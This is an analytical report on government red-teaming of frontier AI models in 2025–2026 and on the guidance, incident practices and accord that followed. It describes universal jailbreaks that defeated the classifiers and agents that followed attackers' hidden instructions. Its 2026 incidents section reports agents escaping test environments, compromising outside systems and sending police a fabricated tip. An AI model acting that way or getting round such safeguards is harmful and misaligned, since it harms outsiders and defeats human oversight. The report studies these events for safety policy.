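UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked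 again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

OpenAI says this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further classifier training. OpenAI also says that UK AISI considers the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered many warnings, and OpenAI expects it would have banned such a user. This is plausible, but the tests could not confirm it because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers.

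Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with protection ranging from none to complete, documents on the classifiers' design and known weaknesses, and the live scores the classifiers gave each conversation. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic says it patched some of them, and that one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the whole system instead of just blocking that attack. At the time of writing, Anthropic was still using a more recent discovery to improve its safeguards.

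Anthropic gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. It attributes the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without distinguishing the American ones from the British, so readers cannot tell whether the redesign followed from CAISI's work, UK AISI's or both.

Testers' deep access makes testing more efficient, but it also makes a safeguard look weaker than it would to an outside attacker, who cannot see a classifier's scores or read the company's list of known weaknesses. OpenAI makes this point about its own case, and the point is fair as long as that information stays secret.

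The two governments confirmed the accounts only in general terms. CAISI (2025) said the companies had described "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations", and referred readers to the companies for details. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but published no findings of its own.

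### What the system cards of 2026 report

OpenAI described tests by both institutes in its system card for GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. Each institute received a version close to the final model and another that refused less often.

CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a vulnerability-finding benchmark and on "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Experts who probed the model by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI and other agencies examined whether the model could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They saw no broad increase in capability compared with a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse. The card does not include CAISI's scores or the number of tasks.

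The risk could still be high despite CAISI's finding of "no broad increase." OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in biological and chemical capability, and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that the model beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. Both findings are compatible with CAISI's result if GPT-5 was already very capable.

UK AISI tested both the model's abilities and its safeguards against hacking. After six hours of expert work, it had developed a universal jailbreak that drew harmful answers to every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside testers.

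Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepted that the updated safeguards might hold, and that monitoring and account bans add protection. The objection is sound. Blocking known jailbreaks would not fully answer it, because an attacker could look for a new one. A better check would be to give UK AISI's experts the updated system and see whether they still needed only six hours.

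The card doesn't make clear whether the capability results influenced the release. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below "Critical", the highest level of hacking capability in its safety framework, citing mainly its own test, in which the model failed to produce a complete working attack on widely used, well-defended software.

Anthropic's system cards have also included government tests. A card published in February 2026 lists red-teaming with CAISI among its biological risk evaluations. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 5* quotes a later card, which says UK AISI found that Claude Opus 5 performed slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5 on hacking.

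GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", but does not name the external testers. OpenAI reports separately that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. These figures come from the company's own tests and don't show whether government testing contributed to the improvement.

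### What ten attempts can show

A capability test can produce a striking result from very few attempts. In April 2026, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

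The observed rate is 30%, but the true rate, meaning the share of successes over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. If the true rate is *p*, the share of successes in *n* independent attempts has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every value of *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations. For 3 successes in 10, the limits are the two solutions of

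|0.3 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10),

which are about 0.11 and 0.60. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%.

The same calculation gives wide, overlapping ranges for other models on this simulation. OpenAI reports the GPT-5.5 result, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the result for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

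| Model | Attempts completed | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress on its own. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of progress.

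Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can complete an attack, because a single success proves it. If an agency had assumed the model couldn't, this is what it most needs to know. An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate is 11%, five attempts give a 44% chance of at least one success, and if the rate is 60%, the chance is 99%. But ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar results or to decide whether a model falls just above or below a threshold.

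Results also depend on how testers count successes. In its own network simulations, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the model passed 14 of 15 scenarios (93%). A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 81% of the time under this rule, so OpenAI's 93% and UK AISI's 1 in 10 are much closer than they look.

More attempts would narrow the range. With 30 successes in 100, for example, it would be about 22% to 40%. Cost is probably one reason for making so few attempts, since UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) in each one. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better than the testers did.

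Even an exact success rate in the simulation would not apply directly to a real company. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the attacker started with access to it. The model could fail without consequence, but in a monitored network a failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

### DualChem and the limits of a larger test

Scale AI worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a chemistry benchmark with 600 questions. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 frontier models and reported that they generally scored around 50%, while the best scored 67%. The margin of error for one model is about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

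Scale's researchers were more surprised by which questions the models answered than by how accurate the answers were. The models often answered questions they had identified as dual-use (open to harmless or harmful use). The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' judgements of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

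Answering a dual-use question is not necessarily a failure, since a chemistry student may need the same procedure as someone making a weapon. The lack of a link between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that the models are not weighing the two purposes at all.

Scale reports these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sound or the grading is fair because the questions are not public. Scale also has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success, since it builds tests for government and business, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could build more in any field officials care about. In addition, accuracy does not measure uplift.

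### The same tests as a way to compare countries

CAISI also uses its tests to compare American and Chinese models. Its reports to American developers are confidential, but it publishes these comparisons for policymakers and for businesses choosing a model.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI's summary doesn't give the rates behind this ratio, so they could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%.

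Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". His statement shows that the department had an interest in the outcome, although that does not make the measurements wrong.

The next major comparison, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam statistics. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), or 50% when the two are equal. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

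On this scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The eight-month figure comes from comparing DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5, an American model of about the same ability released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 close to American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks. It scored far lower on hacking (32% against GPT-5.5's 71%), translating software between programming languages (44% against 78%) and abstract reasoning (46% against 79%).

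CAISI reported results on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and gave the five subjects they covered equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one of these benchmarks each, so a single test could strongly affect the overall score. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of that benchmark. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

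The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised CAISI's report for showing a widening gap when an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It added that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. The criticism about the gap applies better to the trend in CAISI's chart than to its main finding, because CAISI's text describes a lead of roughly eight months without claiming that it is growing. Two indexes built from different tests can also disagree without either being biased.

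In 2025 CAISI said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. This finding in favour of a Chinese model is some evidence that politics did not determine CAISI's results.

The eight-month estimate also soon became outdated. By July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argued that the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggested China might be catching up, though it was still behind the American frontier. The comparisons have had support in Congress. After reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd asked officials to let it keep publishing where possible and praised its work on Chinese models in particular (Budd, 2026).

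### Which repairs can be traced to government testers?

Besides the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA, four sets of changes are publicly linked to government testing, some by stronger evidence than others.

| What the company changed | Who found the problem | Did the testers check the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | OpenAI describes no retest |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI | Yes, in repeated rounds, according to OpenAI |
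| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI, without separate credit | They tested several successive versions, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking | UK AISI | No, because UK AISI could not verify the final set-up |

The ChatGPT Agent case most clearly connects a discovery to a repair, with a named tester, a specific problem and a time for the fix. However, the only evidence that the repair worked is OpenAI's own statement. The evidence of improvement is better for the biological safeguards and the classifiers, because government testers attacked new versions after the changes. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement was due to the government testers, since the companies were also testing the same safeguards in other ways. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards.

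Two things make the companies' accounts more believable. Admitting that outsiders defeated a safeguard is embarrassing, and the institutes directed readers to the 2025 posts when they could have objected to a false account. However, the companies chose which cases to describe, and both they and the institutes benefit from stories in which a tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it. A flaw that a company chose not to fix is much less likely to appear in a blog post, so readers can't tell from the published cases how often companies fix what government testers find.

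## Who writes the shared expectations about red-teaming, and what do they say?

Federal agencies write most of the published guidance on red-teaming after consulting companies and others, and following it is voluntary. Companies have more control over the standards promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because the signatories will set those themselves. The agencies' earlier guidance is mostly about people who misuse models, but in October 2026 agencies also began asking developers to red-team the controls on their own AI agents.

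### How companies can influence the guidance

The simplest way to contribute is to comment on a draft. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of the AI 800-1 misuse guidelines, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

A company can also join NIST's AI consortium, whose members advise the institute through task groups. Task Group 8 deals with what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the group's members gave feedback on the October 2026 practices, so some of the organisations the practices are meant for probably helped shape them.

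Research agreements let a company help make the tests. Scale AI built the chemistry benchmark DualChem under a February 2025 agreement with CAISI. The company's head of policy told FedScoop that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale therefore had more influence over how the test measures a risk than over which risk it measures.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a place to work out common practices. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop on 14 May, covers how the Forum shares information. The slides distinguish this continuing exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body. The October practices build on NIST's May workshop,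 but the Forum was only one of many participants there. More than 400 people took part, including academics and civil society groups.

Direct talks with the White House leave the least public record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework for covered frontier models, but neither the draft nor their comments are public. The administration openly prefers this approach. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the administration presented the Accord in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

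### Has a company's comment changed a text?

Companies' comments probably influence NIST's guidance, but there appears to be no public case in which one company's comment can be shown to have changed it. Showing this would require a comment requesting a change, the text before and after, and some explanation from NIST of why it made the change. NIST described its main revisions to AI 800-1 without attributing any of them to a particular commenter.

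The closest match is to a request from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, that the U.S. AI Safety Institute label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. According to a footnote in the second draft, some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and the recommended practices may then serve mainly to make progress towards them. This is close to what the SIIA wanted, but the footnote doesn't use the word "aspirational", and other commenters may have made the same point.

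Other groups also claim some success, which, if true, would mean companies were not the only ones with influence. The AI Alliance, an industry group that supports open AI models, says that NIST adopted "many" of its recommendations, but doesn't list them. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, asked for objectives that follow a model's life from before training to after an incident, and the second draft has a diagram that places its objectives in such a cycle. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback.

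The June order's shorter period of early access may be another example. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The change suited developers, but this doesn't prove that they caused it.

It may be even harder to trace who influenced NIST's newer guidance. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, its draft guidance on benchmark tests, although someone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

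### What NIST asks of a red team

AI 800-1 is the more relevant of the two documents, but it is still a draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published it in July 2024, revised it in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March 2025. No final version appears to have followed. The draft cites three sources of authority, of which only the National AI Initiative Act is still in force.

Under the draft, the red team should be independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing people for their ability to succeed at the task, setting a measure of success and rewarding them for reaching it. Otherwise, a red team may find nothing because it is unskilled or unmotivated, and its report would look the same as one on a secure model.

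The developer should also compare the team's skills, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and make up for any shortfall. In the crossword example, a few solvers attacked the puzzle assistant for a week, but thousands of readers could keep trying all year. The newspaper could narrow the gap by showing the solvers the assistant's hidden instructions, or by letting them attack one part of the problem at a time.

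For each exercise, the developer should record:

- the risk that the exercise addresses and the goal it set the team;
- who was on the team, and what expertise they had;
- the team's time, resources and access to the model;
- how far the team succeeded, and how its members interpret the result.

These records would fill many of the gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of government testing. The draft recommends publishing methods and results in as much detail as public safety allows, but it lets developers share sensitive details only with national security authorities. A developer could therefore follow the draft closely without telling the public much.

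The draft also covers what developers should do after a test. A developer should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. If it adds safeguards in response to a finding, it should consider red-teaming the model again with them in place. It should also consider leaving a "margin of safety", since attackers will keep learning after the release. If it still can't manage the risk adequately, it should decide whether to change or delay the release. The published descriptions of CAISI's testing agreements include no such step. But each developer sets its own risk tolerance, so two developers could follow the draft and make opposite decisions about the same model.

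The draft of AI 800-1 recommends red-teaming more than the model itself. If theft of the model would be dangerous, the draft suggests hiring security testers to try to break into the developer's systems. It also recommends red-teaming the tools that detect misuse after release, paying outside researchers who report flaws, and promising not to sue those who act in good faith.

AI 800-2 is narrower and covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. Its three parts deal with choosing a benchmark that suits the test's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, the advice also covers models that cheat during tests, internet access, and how to state uncertainty. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark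 Evaluations*. By early December there appeared to be no final version.

This is useful for capability evaluations but gives little direct help to a team trying to get past a safeguard. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. A July 2026 guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also excludes safeguard testing, even the parts that evaluators can automate. NIST's most detailed published advice on red-teaming safeguards therefore seems to be a draft almost two years old.

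### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers learned that their own tests could harm outsiders. OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. By his own count, the true number is probably more than 80, and he says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Those affected included an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia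 police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures, such as a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left test machines connected to the internet. The totals are rough because they depend on what counts as a separate incident, and Mitiga has an interest in the problem.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance on how organisations that train or test AI agents should prepare for and respond to incidents. A lawyers' summary in the National Law Review sets out the ten voluntary practices and the definitions behind them.

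A control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implied limits set by their operator. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Suppose a company asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of an online shop. If the agent attacks the real shop on its own initiative, that is a control incident. If it tries to reach the real shop and a barrier stops it, that could be a near-miss. If it attacks the real shop because a criminal planted an instruction in a page it read, that is not a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. Control incidents need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages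 to outsiders and movements of machinery.

The practices follow the order in which a company would deal with an incident:

| Stage | Practices | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Restrict what agents can reach, test the controls, and assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, and stop the agents involved |
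| Recover | 7 | Verify containment before restarting |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Inform affected parties, the government and the public |

The October practices treat the agent itself as the possible adversary, whereas the red team in AI 800-1 plays a person who wants to misuse the model. Under the October practices, companies should use both people and AI systems to red-team the controls that restrict what the agent can do, before putting those controls into use. The agencies add that a company should use AI systems for this only if out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard, a small news site that quotes the document.

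Companies should red-team their monitors too. Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's output, which could contain something that misleads them. The agencies advise treating this output as potentially hostile and keeping agents away from the monitoring system and its logs. They also want companies to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess the controls, the monitoring and the procedures for detecting incidents.

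Before a training run, evaluation or deployment, a company should do a structured risk assessment. One assessment can cover several runs. The company should start or resume the work only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes it harder for leaders to say later that they didn't know about a risk. But the same leaders also want the model finished, and neither published summary mentions a maximum level of risk they may accept. After an incident, the company should document the decision to restart and the remaining risk. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

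Under the reporting practices, a company should first notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and share a timeline and transcripts with those responding to the incident. It must also meet any legal duty to report to CISA or law enforcement. The agencies then invite it to send CAISI and the NSA AI Security Center details of control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, it should disclose incidents publicly where appropriate, as early as feasible. These practices might have shortened some of the delays of 2026 if they had existed earlier. TechRadar reports, for example, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach.

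He objects that the document is written for laboratories and not for their victims, and that its definition leaves out agents that attackers have hijacked. The first objection is partly right, because the practices give outside organisations little advice on protecting themselves, though these organisations would benefit if developers followed the practices on notification. Leaving out hijacked agents is reasonable in a document about agents that depart from their instructions, as long as other guidance covers hijacking. NIST is considering how to include misuse and malfunction in its main guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk.

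With these practices, agencies also returned to the concern that models might escape human control, which had become less prominent in federal testing policy since the Biden administration. They now have a shared definition of such behaviour and want reports of it. The practices could affect companies even without a legal duty. The National Law Review's contributor, a lawyer who also takes part in NIST's consortium, expects courts, insurers and business partners to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

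### What the Accord promises

Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company is to have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to technical systems.
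2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external teams.

The companies also agree to meet and set standards and best practices. None of the four layers mentions red-teaming or gives a government agency a role in the tests. The signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but appear to have no agreement.

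The Accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and which standards they should apply. The auditor's task is to check that controls are "operating as intended", so if a company intends its monitor to review one in every hundred agent actions, an auditor could confirm that it does without asking whether that is enough. The October practices could give auditors a more demanding standard, but the Accord came first and does not refer to them.

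On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first deadlines, as CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment for board committees is weaker, as they "will aim" to meet by the same day to review compliance. The White House's list of attendees names SpaceX instead of xAI, which is also one of Elon Musk's companies.

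These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the work will be harder to judge. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start by helping to write the standards they will later use. That would be practical but would make them less independent when they judge the results. The White House statement, as reported, also doesn't make clear whether all six companies will adopt the same minimum or each will set its own.

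### Is industry writing its own rules?

This criticism applies most to the Accord. The companies choose the controls, set the minimum standards, hire the auditors and appoint the committees from their own boards. Trump himself called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The firm notes that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, which the Accord lacks.

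The charge is weaker against the October practices. Companies commented on them, but three agencies issued them, and CAISI drew on its own experience of testing frontier models. Some of the requests are also inconvenient for developers, such as inviting outside assessors and telling victims what happened. AI 800-1 falls in between, because an agency wrote it but left each developer to decide how much risk to accept. Some in industry still wanted a larger role in that document. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the SIIA, urged the institute to have its consortium develop and red-team the draft, and to consider whether companies could feasibly comply.

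Defenders of industry's role reply that only developers know the systems well enough to write workable rules. Mondaq's article on the Accord argues similarly that developers have technical knowledge regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could soon become obsolete. The joint tests of 2025 partly support this argument, since government testers worked with prototypes and design documents that only the companies could supply. But while developers know the most about how their systems work, they don't always know the most about how the systems fail or what an attacker would want from them. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and Anthropic needed the National Nuclear Security Administration to tell it what a dangerous nuclear conversation looks like.

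Developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them about methods, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears much of that risk and developers profit from an early release. It makes more sense for developers to propose tests while someone else sets the limits and approves the auditors. Agencies could also publish the comments they receive and explain which ones they accepted, so that outsiders could see where companies had influenced the outcome.

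### Could shared standards break competition law?

The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' meetings to establish standards may raise antitrust concerns. US competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, so the risk depends on what the companies agree. The firm adds that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. No ruling on those claims appeared to be public by early December.

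A shared testing method is relatively easy to defend. If the six companies agree on how to check whether an agent can tamper with its monitor, each can still build and release what it likes, and customers can compare the results. An agreement to wait 60 days after testing before releasing a new model is riskier. It might give testers the time they need, but it would also delay products and relieve each company of the worry that a rival will launch first. Even a testing standard could restrict competition if smaller developers couldn't afford to meet it and large customers refused to buy from anyone who didn't.

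Trump's signature does not remove this risk, because exemptions from competition law generally come from Congress. If each company sets its own minimum standards by 31 January, the legal risk is smaller, but the standards may differ too much for outsiders to compare. Companies usually face less legal risk when they jointly petition the government, or when each decides separately to follow an agency's guidance. This gives them a reason to want NIST to write any standard on how long to test a model before release, rather than agree on one in their own meetings.

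## Which part of government is in charge?

No single office is in charge. The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, CAISI is the companies' official contact for testing, and the president's advisers settle the biggest disputes. During 2026 the White House took more control of CAISI, which lost two directors and published few model assessments after June.

### Who has which job on paper

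Executive Order 14409 assigns the classified cyber tests and the release framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. NIST sets out CAISI's mandate on its website. The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which President Trump announced on social media on 4 October 2026.

| Body | Testing | Thresholds | Companies | Advice to the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
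| CAISI | Leads unclassified tests | Has a say only through NIST, which the other agencies must consult | Main contact for testing and research | Not directly |
| NSA | Helps build the classified cyber tests | Its director decides which models are covered | Helps protect models from theft | Not directly |
| CISA | Helps build the classified cyber tests | Its director must be consulted | Helps infrastructure operators get defensive tools | Not directly |
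| Treasury | Helps build the classified cyber tests | Helps design the process | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Through its secretary, a cabinet member |
| National Cyber Director | None | Must be consulted | Holds the messages that clear trusted partners | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | None announced | Coordinates federal dealings with AI companies | Yes |

The order gives the Treasury a surprisingly prominent role without explaining why. One reason may be that banks are obvious targets for hackers, and another may be Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's influence. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, called the order a win for Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had both wanted security to count for more in model evaluation.

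Companies may deal with several parts of the government. Both CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force have a mandate to work with them. The order lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" about whether its model is covered, but it doesn't name an office to contact. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that a developer might have to write to CISA, CAISI and the NSA after an incident.

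Formal roles are a poor guide to who made the most important decision of 2026, the Commerce Department's suspension in June of access to Anthropic's most capable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its head reportedly gave or received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the decision resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

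### CAISI's two lost directors

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI and lost the job four days later. AP reported that he was fired, while the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House asked him to resign. Some unnamed officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information quoted a senior Commerce official, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

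The Commerce Department took down its May announcement of CAISI's newest agreements and never explained why. Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cites unnamed sources who said the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order.

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed that order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could continue testing internally. Some officials resented the instruction because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gold describes a wider restriction, under which CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. No written instruction is public. A White House spokeswoman neither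 confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA, whose expertise he praised. He read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers. The text is less clear than that, since it assigns that task to the whole group of agencies and names the director only in the next sentence, about the threshold.

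Fall resigned that summer after three months, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, the Commerce official who oversees NIST, took over temporarily. Representative Ro Khanna later wrote to Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director. In November the head of NIST was still CAISI's acting director, and by early December the administration did not appear to have named anyone else.

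### Has CAISI stopped publishing?

In October, CAISI, which is part of NIST, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with NSA and CISA. On 24 November, it released its draft on measuring uplift for comment. AP's statement earlier that month that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

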